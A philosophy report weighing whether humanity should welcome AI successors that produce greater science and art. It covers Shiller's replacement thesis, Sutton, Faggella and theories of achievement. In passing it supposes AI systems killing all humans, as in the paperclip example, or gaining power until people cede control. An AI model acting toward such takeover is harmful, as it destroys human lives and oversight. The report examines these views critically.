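# Whether a good future needs human achievers or only great achievements

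## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Most people count great science, art and mathematics among the best things human beings have produced. Some hold that such work is good in itself, whoever produces it, and infer that we should welcome a non-human intelligence that produces more and better work, even if it takes our place. Others reply that what we care about is human achievement, or the human beings who achieve. The dispute belongs to value theory, the part of philosophy concerned with which things are good and in what ways. In this report, a *successor* is any non-human intelligence that surpasses humans and might take their place. The usual example is artificial intelligence, though most of the arguments would apply equally to aliens. A *replacement* is a change after which successors exist and humans do not.

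Suppose someone she trusts tells a retired schoolteacher, who has loved mathematics all her life, that a successor will soon prove far more theorems than people ever could, and deeper ones, and then asks her whether it matters if people are still there when it does. She may say no, because she loves the theorems and there will be more of them. Or she may agree with *It’s OK to be biased towards humans*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, which calls a book of wondrous theorems adrift in an empty universe a worthless lump of carbon. The essay says that only a reader makes the book precious and that the reader has to be human, though it uses "human" broadly, to include qualities that some animals share and that friendly aliens might have. The example supports the need for a reader better than the need for a human one, because an empty universe has no readers of any kind, while the teacher has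 to judge a universe of successors, which might have billions.

### What the teacher might value

A thing has *instrumental value* if it is good because it leads to other goods. Money is the standard example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) lists houses and lattes among the goods it leads to. A thing has *final value* if it is valuable for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) suggests finding final value by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need may be good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs may be good because it gives them pleasure. Eventually the only answer left is that something just is good, and that thing has final value. A theorem about prime numbers may have instrumental value because it may help a bank protect its customers' payments. If the teacher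 thinks the theorem is worth having even if nobody ever finds a use for it, she thinks it has final value too. The LessWrong author disagrees, arguing that we prize science because it improves our lives or because it is fun. On that view, a successor's theorems would lose their point once the people they served were gone, unless they served successors whose lives also count.

A thing may also have final value because of its relation to something else. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, separates two contrasts that philosophers often conflate. The first is between final and instrumental value, and the second is between intrinsic value, which rests on a thing's internal properties, and extrinsic value, which rests on its relations. On the traditional view, as Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) describe it in *A Distinction in Value*, to value something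 for its own sake is to value it for its internal properties. The pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation is a well-known case against that view. It may write no better than other pens, yet it seems good for its own sake because of what Lincoln did with it. Traditionalists can answer that the good thing is the connection with Lincoln, and that the pen matters only because one needs it to have that connection. Many philosophers reject this answer and accept *relational final value*. If they are right, a proof might be good for its own sake partly because a person found it, and a successor's proof, identical line for line, would lack that part of the value.

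This also limits what we can learn from the book in the empty universe. G. E. Moore, whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) shaped the modern discussion, advised judging a thing's value by imagining it "in absolute isolation", and the book example is a test of this kind. But isolation removes a thing's relations to other things, so in a universe without Lincoln, Lincoln's pen would be just a pen. A thing that seems to have little or no value in isolation may therefore still have final value when those relations are intact.

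Another question is what is supposed to be valuable in mathematics. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. The *product* is whatever the process leaves behind or brings about, such as a proof, a symphony or a cure. The *achievement* includes both the process and the product, and the *achiever* is the agent who carries out the process. A helicopter can set a passenger down on the summit of Everest, which Edmund Hillary and Tenzin Norgay reached by climbing. The product is the same, but only the climbers achieved anything. An acorn's growth into an oak is also a process with a product, but it isn't an achievement. Products differ in worth as well. A cure for cancer is very valuable however anyone came by it, while being on top of a mountain has, in Bradford's judgment, no value in itself.

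Difficulty varies with the agent. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for Jim, a one-armed character in Bradford's essay, but not for most adults. Similarly, a successor that takes a second to produce a proof that would take a human team ten years may end up with the same proof without having achieved what the team would have. So the teacher has to decide whether she cares that the proof exists, that someone struggled to produce it, or about the individual who struggled.

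Another ambiguity is between what is *good for* a being, which makes things go better for that being, and what has *impersonal value*, which makes the world better and need not benefit anyone. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on intrinsic value, health is good for a villain, but one might well deny that it is a good thing that he is healthy. If a proof has impersonal value, a universe that contains it is to that extent better than one that does not, even if nobody gains by it.

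Philosophers disagree about whether anything is impersonally good. Moore thought so, and struggled to make sense of "good for". Richard Kraut and Korsgaard have each claimed that nothing can be good without being good for someone. Abma, in *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter*, surveys the arguments that one of the two concepts is incoherent or superfluous and finds none of them decisive so far. If Kraut and Korsgaard are right, a theorem that benefits nobody has no value. Their claim would not by itself favour people over successors, because a successor may also be someone for whom proving theorems is good.

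Even if the teacher has made up her mind on all of this, she can respond to what she values in more than one way. She can *promote* a value by acting so that there is more of it, or *preserve* its *bearer*, the particular thing that has the value, by looking after it. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) illustrates the difference by comparing value with mass. Exchanging one three-gram object for another leaves the total mass the same. If value worked like mass, nobody could object to exchanging one valuable thing for another of equal value. Nobody does object when the things exchanged are money. If you pick up a stranger's ten-dollar bill just as one of your own blows into the stranger's hands, neither of you has anything to regret.

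G. A. Cohen, whose argument Nebel examines, held that anyone who happily destroys a fine statue to make way for a slightly better one treats the old statue as a mere vessel of aesthetic value. Nebel agrees that we should care about the things that bear value and not only about the value in them, but he also notes that nobody has reason to hold on to a pleasant sensation when they could have a slightly more pleasant one instead. It is an open question whether humanity, as a bearer of value, is more like the statue or the sensation.

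### Living on, dying out, dying by force

Talk of machines taking over from people covers three outcomes that have little in common morally. Successors might surpass humans but leave them alive. Humans might die out peacefully by having fewer and fewer children. Or successors might kill them all. Only the last two outcomes are replacement.

Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), a blog essay, shows how easily the outcomes can be confused. In its optimistic story, AIs with recognisable hopes and an art of their own colonise the galaxy, while humans either stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they come to prefer robots to real relationships. The essay treats both fates as versions of the same happy ending, but the teacher's question is whether the difference between them matters. In the pessimistic story, a machine bent on making paperclips kills everyone, and it has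 neither consciousness nor art. Readers who are horrified by this story can't tell from their reaction how much of the horror is at the killing and how much is at a future without consciousness or art.

The same essay has a better-controlled case, in which an alien fleet approaches, intending to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams like ours. The essay still sides with humanity because of basic rights to life, liberty and property, and it is most willing to accept AI successors that do not want to replace us by force.

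Someone who thinks a universe of successors would be better can still share that verdict on the murders that bring it about, just as one can condemn killing a mediocre painter to free the studio for a genius. So the wrongness of killing doesn't settle the teacher's question. Peaceful decline is a clearer test, because everyone lives a full life and only people are missing at the end.

The boundaries are not sharp. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes how cheap copying of digital minds could drive wages down towards the cost of running a machine, which may be less than a human needs to survive. If people died out that way, nobody would have attacked them, yet few would call the decline peaceful. Consent makes a difference too. The LessWrong author favours humans but accepts that future people might be satisfied enough with an AI they had made to entrust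 their future to it, and holds that the choice would be theirs.

Chess is a small, real example of people continuing an activity after machines have surpassed them at it. According to Astral Codex Ten, teams of grandmasters and chess engines could beat engines alone for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, but the human partner now adds nothing. People still play each other, and Bradford, writing in 2016, lists winning at chess among her everyday examples of achievement.

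### Three futures in numbers

Suppose that all great works were equally great and could be counted, and that history could go in one of three ways.

| Future | Works by humans | Works by successors | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humans alone | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Successors alone | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both together | 50 | 900 | 950 |

The figures count only the works produced, not how hard they were to make or who enjoyed them. The row for successors alone would be the same whether humans were massacred or declined gently.

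Someone who cares only about the number of great works ranks successors alone first, both together a close second and humans alone far behind. The order is reversed for someone who values only human works. Views in between can put both together first. If a human work counts for *w* times as much as a successor's, humans alone scores 100*w*, successors alone 1,000, and both together 900 + 50*w*. Both together then beats successors alone when *w* is greater than 2, and it beats humans alone when *w* is less than 18.

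Someone might instead give human works no extra weight but value the presence of people for its own sake. That adds the same amount to the value of every future with people in it. A future with both humans and successors is then always better than one with humans alone, and it is better than one with successors alone if the presence of people is worth more than 50 great works.

Successors can prove theorems while people are still around. The shared future has 950 works instead of 1,000 only because people use land, energy and materials that successors could have turned into another 100 works, and make only 50 themselves. If people lived on resources that successors had no use for, the total would be 1,050, and even someone who values nothing but works would want people to stay. So the values conflict only when resources are scarce and successors would make more works from them than people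 do.

Successors might get a great deal more from the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one human life for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. They argue that this ratio would be a powerful reason to favour digital minds when energy is scarce. They discuss well-being rather than great works, though they consider achievement among the goods in which digital minds might exceed us. How much great work would be forgone by keeping humans also depends on how much humans use. If humans kept the Earth while successors had the rest of the galaxy, the works forgone might be a tiny fraction of the total.

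How the teacher should answer depends on how well the numbers in the table measure value. If the value of mathematics lies in its products, the 1,000 needs no adjustment. If it lies in overcoming difficulty, theorems that come easily to a successor may be worth less. If a work needs a conscious mind to create or experience it, the works of an unconscious successor with no conscious audience may have no value. The answer also depends on whether the achievements of different agents can be added together, so that a larger total could make up for the loss of a smaller one. How much weight to give the human column depends on whether humanity, being here already, has a claim to continue even against something better, whether a work is worth more because a human did it, and whether people's current projects lose their point if no human carries them on. People may also be entitled to prefer their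 own kind, or may owe something to those now alive, whatever the totals are.

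## The argument for welcoming a superior intelligence

Anyone who would welcome a successor for the sake of its science and art relies on five premises.

1. Great achievements have final value.
2. That value does not depend on who the achiever is.
3. More and greater achievements make an outcome better, other things being equal.
4. A successor would produce more and greater achievements than humans would.
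5. We should want the better outcome.

Together, the five premises imply that we should want a successor to take our place, provided that nothing else of comparable importance disappears along with humans. In the running example, adding successors to a world of humans raises the number of great works from 100 to 950, and the disappearance of the humans then raises it to 1,000. So 850 of the 900 extra works, about 94 per cent, come from adding successors, and only 50 come from losing the humans. Other figures would divide the gain differently. But someone can accept all five premises, want successors very much, and still think that 50 more works would not make up for losing everything else that human life contains.

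### The support for each premise

The usual case for the first premise compares two equally pleasant societies, one whose people have worked out why stars shine and have written operas, and another whose people take a harmless drug and have discovered nothing. Most people think the first society is better, and pleasure cannot explain the difference because both have the same amount. A sceptic who thinks we value science only for its benefits and the enjoyment it brings can answer that we never quite believe the drug is harmless, and instead picture its users as bored or dying of diseases that some biological research would have cured.

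The main support for the second premise is consistency. The schoolteacher admired Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes without asking where Euclid came from. She also admires discoveries by strangers, foreigners and people whose opinions would have appalled her. If radio astronomers picked up an alien proof of a problem that had defeated mathematicians for centuries, she would presumably admire that too, whatever kind of creature had written it. She would therefore need a special reason not to admire a machine's discoveries.

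The argument depends mainly on the alien, because everyone earlier in the series is human, and a person who thinks that humanity is what counts would expect us to admire all of them. Admiration for the alien's proof is evidence that the proof has value, but not that it has as much value as the same proof by a person, or that the teacher would accept one in exchange for the other. A French composer can admire German music without reservation and still be sorry if no French person ever wrote music again. If *w* is again the weight of a human work relative to a successor's, the argument counts against views on which a successor's works have no value. It is compatible with a *w* of 3, at which the shared future scores 1,050 and successors alone score 1,000, but anyone who sets *w* above 1 still needs to explain what the extra weight is for.

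The third premise seems to follow from the first. If it is good that the world contains one great proof, it should be good that it contains another, and better still if the second is deeper. Few people think that Bach had no reason to write a second Passion after the first. More achievement can be better when nothing is lost, but a large gain of one kind may not make up for the total loss of another, and replacement would end human achievement altogether.

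The fourth premise is a prediction. A mind that works faster than ours, forgets nothing and does not die at eighty should get further with a hard problem, and it might open up fields that we lack the senses or the patience for. *The End Is Only the Beginning*, in The American Scholar, includes a passage in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a posthuman of 170 who has "invented entirely new art forms". Bostrom's posthuman is an enhanced person and not a replacement for people, but the same reasoning about ability applies to a replacement.

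A successor would have to care about science and art as well as be capable of them. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, points out that even a machine with some dull goal will study physics as a means to it. But if art comes mostly from a drive to show off to other individuals, an AI without that drive might not make any. Alexander also suspects that music is an accident of how human brains work. The successors' 1,000 works might then include a lot of physics and no music.

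We might also be unable to recognise a successor's works as greater. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, in The New Atlantis, criticises such hopes and argues that what triumphant robots considered good might have nothing to do with what we do. It compares us to the large-eyed lemur among our distant ancestors, which could not have imagined a good human life and would be terrified if placed in one. The objection has more force against opera than against mathematics, where a proof works or fails whatever its author is like. Even in mathematics, though, it is partly a matter of judgment which theorems are deep and which are merely true.

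The fifth premise sounds like a truism, and it is true by definition for philosophers who define the better of two outcomes as the one it is fitting to prefer. But people often seem to prefer what they think is worse, and without embarrassment. A father at a school race may believe it would be slightly better if another boy, who has trained harder all year, won, and still hope that his own son wins. His hope doesn't seem mistaken. The premise is also about what to want, not what to do, so it doesn't justify killing anyone.

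### From ideal utilitarianism to the worthy successor

The instruction to promote knowledge and beauty has a long history in ethics. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham held that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. Hastings Rashdall, an Oxford philosopher and clergyman, agreed that we should produce as much good as possible, but he counted virtue and intellectual life as goods alongside happiness. He called this view *ideal utilitarianism* in *The Theory of Good and Evil* (1907), and philosophers now also apply the name to Moore's position in *Principia Ethica*.

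Neither Moore nor Rashdall fully supports the argument for replacement. Moore thought the greatest goods were personal affection and the enjoyment of beautiful things. He thought knowledge had little or no value by itself, though it was an essential part of larger goods. A follower of Moore would therefore consider a successor's friendships as well as its theorems, and would value a symphony mainly for its listeners' enjoyment of it. Rashdall put virtue above intellectual goods.

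Rashdall also applied his reasoning to human beings. He wrote in the same book that a higher life for a small number of white people would require sacrificing the lower well-being, and perhaps the existence, of countless Chinese and black people. His beliefs about race were false, but few of us would accept the inference even if they had been true. The inference is wrong partly because it requires a sacrifice, which a peaceful decline would avoid, but that may not be the only reason.

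The recent enthusiasts for a successor are mostly engineers and entrepreneurs, and they value different things. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave them a lasting image in *Mind Children* (1988). He foresaw a world in which our "own artificial progeny" have usurped us and a civilisation spreads outward from the sun, "converting nonlife into mind". He seems to have valued mind itself and wanted as much of it as possible. He also held that a person is a pattern of processes that could survive a move from a brain to a machine. If he was right, people who made the move would be among the successors and would have lost only their bodies. The critic in The New Atlantis doubts this, because a machine with a different memory, senses and perception of time might be no closer to the original person than an adult is to the baby they once were.

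Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. He gave four reasons: no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, so there is no consensus about how to run the world; researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. The last of these could happen without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture text that gives its author's views, not the company's, describes firms whose AI systems make discoveries and negotiate contracts better than people can. Competition would then push human managers to give up control. The lecturer does not see this as a positive vision.

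Sutton thinks succession is inevitable, but death is inevitable too, so he needs a separate reason to welcome succession. One reason he gives is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand themselves, and understanding intelligence would be a triumph of that effort. He also argues from what he calls the point of view of the universe. Animals and people replicate without knowing how their own minds work, whereas designed intelligences would be made by minds that understood how intelligence works and could therefore change it. He ranks the arrival of such intelligences with the beginnings of stars, planets and life. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he recommends embracing it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He says we can choose to see AIs as our offspring and "celebrate their achievements", or be horrified by them. Patel replied that kinship is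 little reason to welcome successors, because the Nazis were human and we would not happily hand the future to a generation of them. Sutton wants any change to be voluntary.

Calling AIs our offspring is hard to reconcile with the second premise. Parents are proud of what their children do because the children are theirs. If we celebrate an AI's theorems for the same reason, the value we see in them depends on who the achiever is, and we would have no such reason to celebrate better theorems from aliens. A defender of the five premises therefore has to give up pride in our mind children as well as pride in our species.

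The best-known quarrel on the subject took place at Elon Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015. According to a press report quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Musk of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to future digital life forms, and Musk agreed that he was pro-human. The word, usually spelt *speciesist*, comes from animal ethics, where it means someone who discounts a being's interests because of its species. Musk gave a fuller account in court in 2026, when he was suing OpenAI, which he had helped to found. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* reports his testimony that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page answered that this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". This is one party's recollection of a private conversation, and it was useful to Musk, who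 traced OpenAI's origin to the insult, as Fortune (2026) reported.

If Musk remembers correctly, Page cared that intelligence should survive and did not mention what it should achieve. The charge of speciesism also gives little support to the five premises. Equal concern for the interests of every being does not justify wiping out humans, who have interests too, and it does not apply to theorems, which have none. The schoolteacher could weigh a machine's suffering as much as her own and still think there is something particularly good about a proof that a person found.

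Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, uses the phrase *worthy successor* for an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace humanity. He organised a symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, which the journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella told the audience that they could "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask cosmic questions instead. In Samuel's account, he argues that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe and that humanity carries it for now. If AI can carry it further, and generate bliss and kinds of moral value we could never dream of, he thinks we should let it. LeBigData's *Et après l'humain ?*, a French article on an earlier gathering in San Francisco, reports that he nonetheless wants to slow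 AI down so that people can make sure it is heading in the right direction.

Samuel considers the view influential, and she notes that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there. But attendance is weak evidence of agreement: one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said that AI should be a tool for human flourishing. A researcher from a large AI company did tell her that he would not mind if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. He too valued the successor partly for its connection with us.

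Sutton is the only one of these people who speaks of achievements, and the difference matters in practice. Faggella might be satisfied with a successor that spent a billion years in conscious bliss and never proved anything, but the schoolteacher would be disappointed. She might be glad of an unconscious machine's theorems, though in Faggella's view that machine would have let the flame go out.

### Shiller's argument from well-being

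The most careful philosophical case for replacement is Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), which begins with two assumptions. The first is that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for happiness. Shiller concedes that including consciousness is controversial, and he argues for it only briefly. If artificial parts can do the work of neurons, he says, we could build creatures that act as we do, and we would be under considerable pressure to think that they have experiences too.

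The second assumption is that we could fairly easily create artificial people without human faults. Evolution shaped our bodies and minds for survival rather than well-being, so we age, want things we cannot have and treat each other cruelly. Designers could aim at well-being directly. However, Balistreri (2024) argues in *Why Should We Build Artificial People?* that programming an artificial person to follow our chosen goals would be wrong, because it would deny that person the chance to choose a life. Education would be permissible, but an educated person can reject what they were taught. If Balistreri is right, Shiller's designers could not guarantee the good character of their creations without wronging them.

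Shiller's argument then needs a principle about future generations. Almost anything we do on a large scale affects who meets and has children together, and so changes who will exist. If we keep polluting, the people who live in the warmer world will owe their existence to our pollution, and as long as their lives are worth living, they cannot say that it made them worse off. Most of us still think the pollution is wrong. The underlying idea, which Shiller calls the *Future Nonmaleficence Principle*, is that we should not improve our own lives at a far greater cost to future generations, even if the choice affects which beings will exist. From this he moves to the *Future Beneficence Principle*, which is that we should make future generations much better off whenever we can do so at a "comparatively low cost to ourselves", even if this changes who they will be.

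He thinks the principles must be accepted or rejected together, for two reasons. First, the difference between harming and failing to benefit breaks down in these cases, because no particular future person ends up worse off than he or she would have been. A rule against lowering future well-being can then only be a rule against choosing the future with less of it, which amounts to a rule in favour of choosing the future with more. Second, nearly every large policy does some harm in the distant future. If benefits had no weight against those harms, we could hardly adopt any policy.

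This second argument shows that benefits matter, but not that they matter as much as harms. One could also resist the first argument by holding that every future person has a claim to a decent life, and that pollution is wrong because it brings about lives that fall short of one. That would condemn ruining the climate without requiring us to replace people who live decently with beings who live superbly. To rule this out, Shiller would have to show that the only sensible objection to pollution concerns the general level of well-being, but he does not attempt to explain our obligations to the future in that much detail.

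Shiller argues that human lives are far from the best possible and that artificial lives could come much closer. Artificial creatures could also make better use of the land, energy and materials that both they and humans need. From his principle, he concludes that once we can design creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them. This is the *Artificial Replacement Thesis*. Shiller compares it with Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, under which prospective parents should select, of the children they could have, the one with the best expected life. Balistreri also thinks that Savulescu's principle extends to artificial persons, since it concerns how happy a child will be and not what the child is made of. Shiller prefers his own principle because it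 takes in all later generations, and the benefits of a lasting utopia would keep accumulating.

Shiller argues that creating new beings will probably be easier than improving humans, because nobody built human bodies and minds for repair, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space.

The thesis is more limited than its name suggests. Shiller rules out force and suicide. Humans would give way over generations, either by having artificial children instead of natural ones or by having fewer and fewer children, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. Nobody would lose the right to have a child. Shiller would even accept keeping a token number of people in small communities for diversity. He leaves open whether it would be wrong for us to carry on, and claims only that stepping aside is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

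Shiller also invites readers who reject the thesis to conclude that one of the argument's assumptions is false. They might deny that we could create artificial minds or know that we had, find something irreplaceable in humans, or hold that we owe future generations little. They could also object that the principle applies only when the "comparatively low cost to ourselves" condition is met. Shiller thinks of this cost mainly as discomfort and loneliness, which a gentle decline would keep small. But if people now alive care deeply that there should be humans after them, the cost may be too high for the principle to apply, even if nobody is uncomfortable.

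### Putting achievement in place of well-being

If achievement is simply one of the things that make a life go well, as some philosophers believe, Shiller's argument can accommodate it with little difficulty. The five premises include the stronger claim that achievements have impersonal value. The principle Shiller needs would then be that we should increase the great achievements of the future when we can do so at little sacrifice, and its counterpart would be that we must not reduce them for a small gain.

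To test the achievement version of Shiller's argument, suppose a generation could heat its homes a little more cheaply by a method that would leave its descendants just as happy and healthy, but with no gift for music or mathematics. Some people will think this as bad as polluting the air, while others will ask who the victim is. Shiller could start from wide agreement about the climate, but the achievement version has no comparable agreement to start from.

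His assumptions also change. His artificial creatures must be conscious to have well-being, but a proof may be just as good if an unconscious machine wrote it. The argument therefore needs weaker factual assumptions, though its conclusion is less appealing. Lacking human faults greatly improves his creatures' well-being but might not improve their work, since Newton was vindictive and Van Gogh was miserable, and both achieved a great deal. If achievement were the only good, we would have to prefer a race of miserable geniuses to a happy human population that produced less, and hardly anyone who loves mathematics would go that far. The clause "other things being equal" in the third premise avoids this conclusion, but it also means the argument doesn't apply to successors who would be better at science but worse off than we are.

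Valuing achievement also gives successors less reason to use up resources than valuing happiness does. A thousand happy lives contain about a thousand times as much happiness as one, so Shiller has a reason to fill the Earth with them, but proving the same theorem a thousand times adds little to proving it once. If successors could find most of the theorems worth finding with a small part of the planet's energy, they would have little use for the rest, and people could keep it. This argument would fail only if the supply of great works were endless and each new one were worth as much as the earlier ones.

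### Which premise each reply denies

| Reply | Premise denied |
|---|---|
| Science and art are good only because they benefit or please someone | 1 |
| A work has no value without a conscious audience | 1 |
| A work has no value without a conscious maker | 2 |
| A work is worth more because a human did it | 2 |
| More achievement by some cannot make up for the end of all achievement by others | 3 |
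| Much of the value lies in overcoming difficulty, and successors would find the work easy | 4 |
| Successors might not care about art or pure science | 4 |
| We have reason to keep humanity even if something better could replace it | 5 |
| We may prefer our own kind | 5 |

Samuel takes the first approach in Vox, writing that value is always value to someone and that we are valuable to us. Her claim, like similar ones from Kraut and Korsgaard, removes the impersonal case for replacing humans, but it gives no reason to favour humans over successors who also care about their own lives.

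*Why I am not a successionist*, an online essay, clearly denies the fifth premise. Its author would rather see our actual descendants spread over the planets than a better successor, even if the total objective value were smaller. In the essay's thought experiment, chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The author thinks that, for the chimpanzees, this is quite unlike evolving into us. The example is hard to interpret, because we may be objecting to the sterilisation and not to the llamas as successors. The author also accepts that a worthy AI successor would be worth trying to build if extinction were nearly unavoidable, and so denies only that we should choose one over our own descendants.

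One objection is that human projects would lose their point if no human carried them on. This challenges the proviso rather than any of the five premises, because it adds a loss that a count of works omits. Appeals to the rights of living people do not challenge the premises either, and they do not apply if a last generation freely decides to have no children.

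## Where the value of an achievement lies

Counting great works means counting products. This is the right way to compare futures if an achievement is worth exactly as much as what it leaves behind, which seems plausible for a cure. But if some of the value lies in doing the work, the count is not enough.

### Effort and the will

Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) gives the fullest theory of the value of doing. Bradford rejects the *Simple Product View*, her name for the view that an achievement is only as valuable as the end it accomplishes. One counterexample is climbing Everest. Another, which Hirji retells in *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2018), involves two novelists whose books are equally good. Smith has the usual good and bad weeks, while Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog, struggles with his mental health and finds the writing agony. Bradford judges Jones's achievement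 clearly greater, and since only the difficulty differs, she concludes that difficulty adds value.

Our sympathy for Jones might affect our view of what he did. Dunkle (2019), in *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, describes another of Bradford's examples, which avoids this problem. In a utopia, people can have whatever they need at the touch of a button, and a pill cures boredom. Bradford thinks they would still set themselves challenges, and concludes that since they would not need to, there must be something worth choosing in difficulty itself. She also points out that real people bake bread and brew beer as hobbies when they could easily buy better. A sceptic can still say that people take on these challenges for fun, because a pill for boredom would not replace the particular pleasure of mastering something.

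Bradford defines difficulty as effort. She rejects the suggestion that complexity in itself makes a task difficult. *Review of Gwen Bradford* (von Kriegstein, 2016) reports her observation that a conversation in your native language is complex but easy, while holding a heavy rock over your head for a couple of minutes is simple but hard. She counts only effort above a certain intensity, since otherwise enough hours of watching television would be more difficult than an hour of all-out exertion. To be an achievement, a task must take enough intense effort for an activity of its kind, and the standard is higher for marathons than for board games.

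Effort alone does not make something an achievement. Someone who follows a dowsing rod across a desert and stumbles on buried treasure has worked hard, but Bradford denies that the find is an achievement, because the treasure hunter did not properly understand what he was doing. Achievers must bring about the product competently, which for Bradford means roughly that they have enough justified true beliefs about how their actions lead to it. Building a robot takes more such beliefs than tying a shoelace. Success need not have been likely, since the winner of a close race might well have lost. Luck can also help, and Bradford counts the development of penicillin as a genuine achievement. Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, calls Alexander Fleming's discovery of the mould's effect a windfall, because it happened when Fleming failed to protect his cultures from contamination.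 Both judgments could be right, since other people worked deliberately for years to turn the discovery into a drug.

Bradford argues that effort is good, even though we spend so much of our lives avoiding it. Her argument rests on *perfectionism*, the theory, with roots in Aristotle, that developing and exercising certain characteristically human capacities is good in itself. She counts a capacity as one of these if nearly everyone exercises it, almost unavoidably, and it seems worth exercising. Perfectionists have nearly always included reason. Bradford adds the will, which we use almost all the time and use most when something is hard. Every achievement exercises the will because it is difficult, and reason because it requires competence. It exercises both in a single process, which Bradford thinks is worth more than the same amounts of willing and reasoning done separately.

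Bradford holds that every achievement has value in the doing, which she calls its *essential value*. A valuable product can add to an achievement's overall value, so finding a cure is worth more than an equally difficult mountain climb.

On Bradford's theory, subsistence farmers and stay-at-home parents lead lives of achievement, and a nine-year-old who struggles with a simple equation may achieve as much, in essential value, as a great mathematician with a new proof. Von Kriegstein disagrees. Swimming a mile is harder for a child than for the Olympic champion Michael Phelps, but Phelps has surely achieved more as a swimmer. Bradford can reply that Phelps's gold medal would have been a remarkable achievement for most swimmers, but she has to add that for him it may have been no greater an achievement than the mile was for the child.

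### Complexity and games

Thomas Hurka also thinks that difficulty is good in itself, but he explains this mainly by complexity. In his half of *Games and the Good*, by Hurka and Tasioulas, he offers a simple model. Every goal that someone achieves, other than by luck, has one unit of value, plus one for each other goal achieved as a means to it. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem from two lemmas, and each lemma from two smaller results. The four small results are worth one unit each, the two lemmas three each and the theorem seven, for a total of 17 units, compared with seven for seven unrelated results.

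A task with many parts is hard because there are more places to fail and more to keep track of. Hurka would give extra value to tasks that call for varied skills or precision, or whose goals extend over more time or more objects. He thinks they share a rational connection to reality. People in Robert Nozick's imaginary *experience machine*, which stimulates the brain to give the pleasure of any activity, may think they are climbing Everest, but they have changed nothing in the world to match their aims. Hurka is less sure about brute physical difficulty, and wonders why we admire weightlifting but not pie-eating contests. On his model, holding up Bradford's rock would have very little value.

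Bradford's example of an easy conversation looks like a problem for Hurka, since a conversation has so many parts. He could reply that a fluent speaker has only a few goals, such as making a friend laugh, and does not aim at each verb ending. By the same reasoning, a successor's proof might involve a million internal steps, but they would add nothing to the achievement if the successor never aimed at any of them.

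Hurka uses games to separate the value of an activity from the value of its product. He takes his definition of a game from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who called playing one "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole and could drop it in by hand, but the rules forbid this, and she accepts them because she wants to play golf. A farmer who can't afford a machine and harvests by hand isn't playing a game, because he would rather have the machine. The value of his crop may also distract us from any value in his work. But a ball in a hole is worth nothing, so if a good round of golf has value in itself, that value must come from the playing.

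People who play for the challenge also love difficulty, and Hurka holds that loving a good thing for what makes it good is a further good. He disagrees with Aristotle, who held that when an activity aims at something beyond itself, the product is better than the activity.

But the product still matters to Hurka. If one activity frees a nation from oppression and an equally difficult one wins a chess tournament, he thinks the first is better in itself as well as in its results, because achieving a good goal has extra value. This creates a problem for utopia. If people could cure every disease by pushing a button, they could still go through the procedures of medicine as a game, but they would lose the good of curing patients who needed them.

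Something similar could happen to human mathematicians in the shared future. If successors would have proved the same theorems a week later, the 50 human works would be as hard to produce as ever, but they would give the world little that it would otherwise have lacked. Human mathematics would then be more like chess. If Hurka is right about games, it would still have some value, but a human work might be worth less than in a future of humans alone.

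### Easy masterpieces and thwarted talent

Hirji accepts much of Bradford's theory but thinks it relies too heavily on the will. Suppose a violinist has practised so much that he can play a difficult Paganini caprice flawlessly and without strain. Bradford says that the performance is no achievement for him, though one could add that acquiring the skill was. Hirji replies that the violinist would have achieved less if he had injured his wrist just before the concert, even though he would have practised just as much. The performance must therefore be a further achievement, and its ease is a sign of how far he has perfected his ability.

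Her other main example comes from Virginia Woolf. William and Judith are equally gifted poets in Elizabethan England. William goes to school, explores the London theatre and writes masterpieces. Judith does chores, marries against her will and writes mediocre sonnets when she can find time. If effort is what counts, Judith may well have achieved more than William, and she would have achieved less with an easier life and better poems. That seems wrong to Hirji. Judith has shown great strength of will, but her circumstances kept her from doing what she could have done as a poet.

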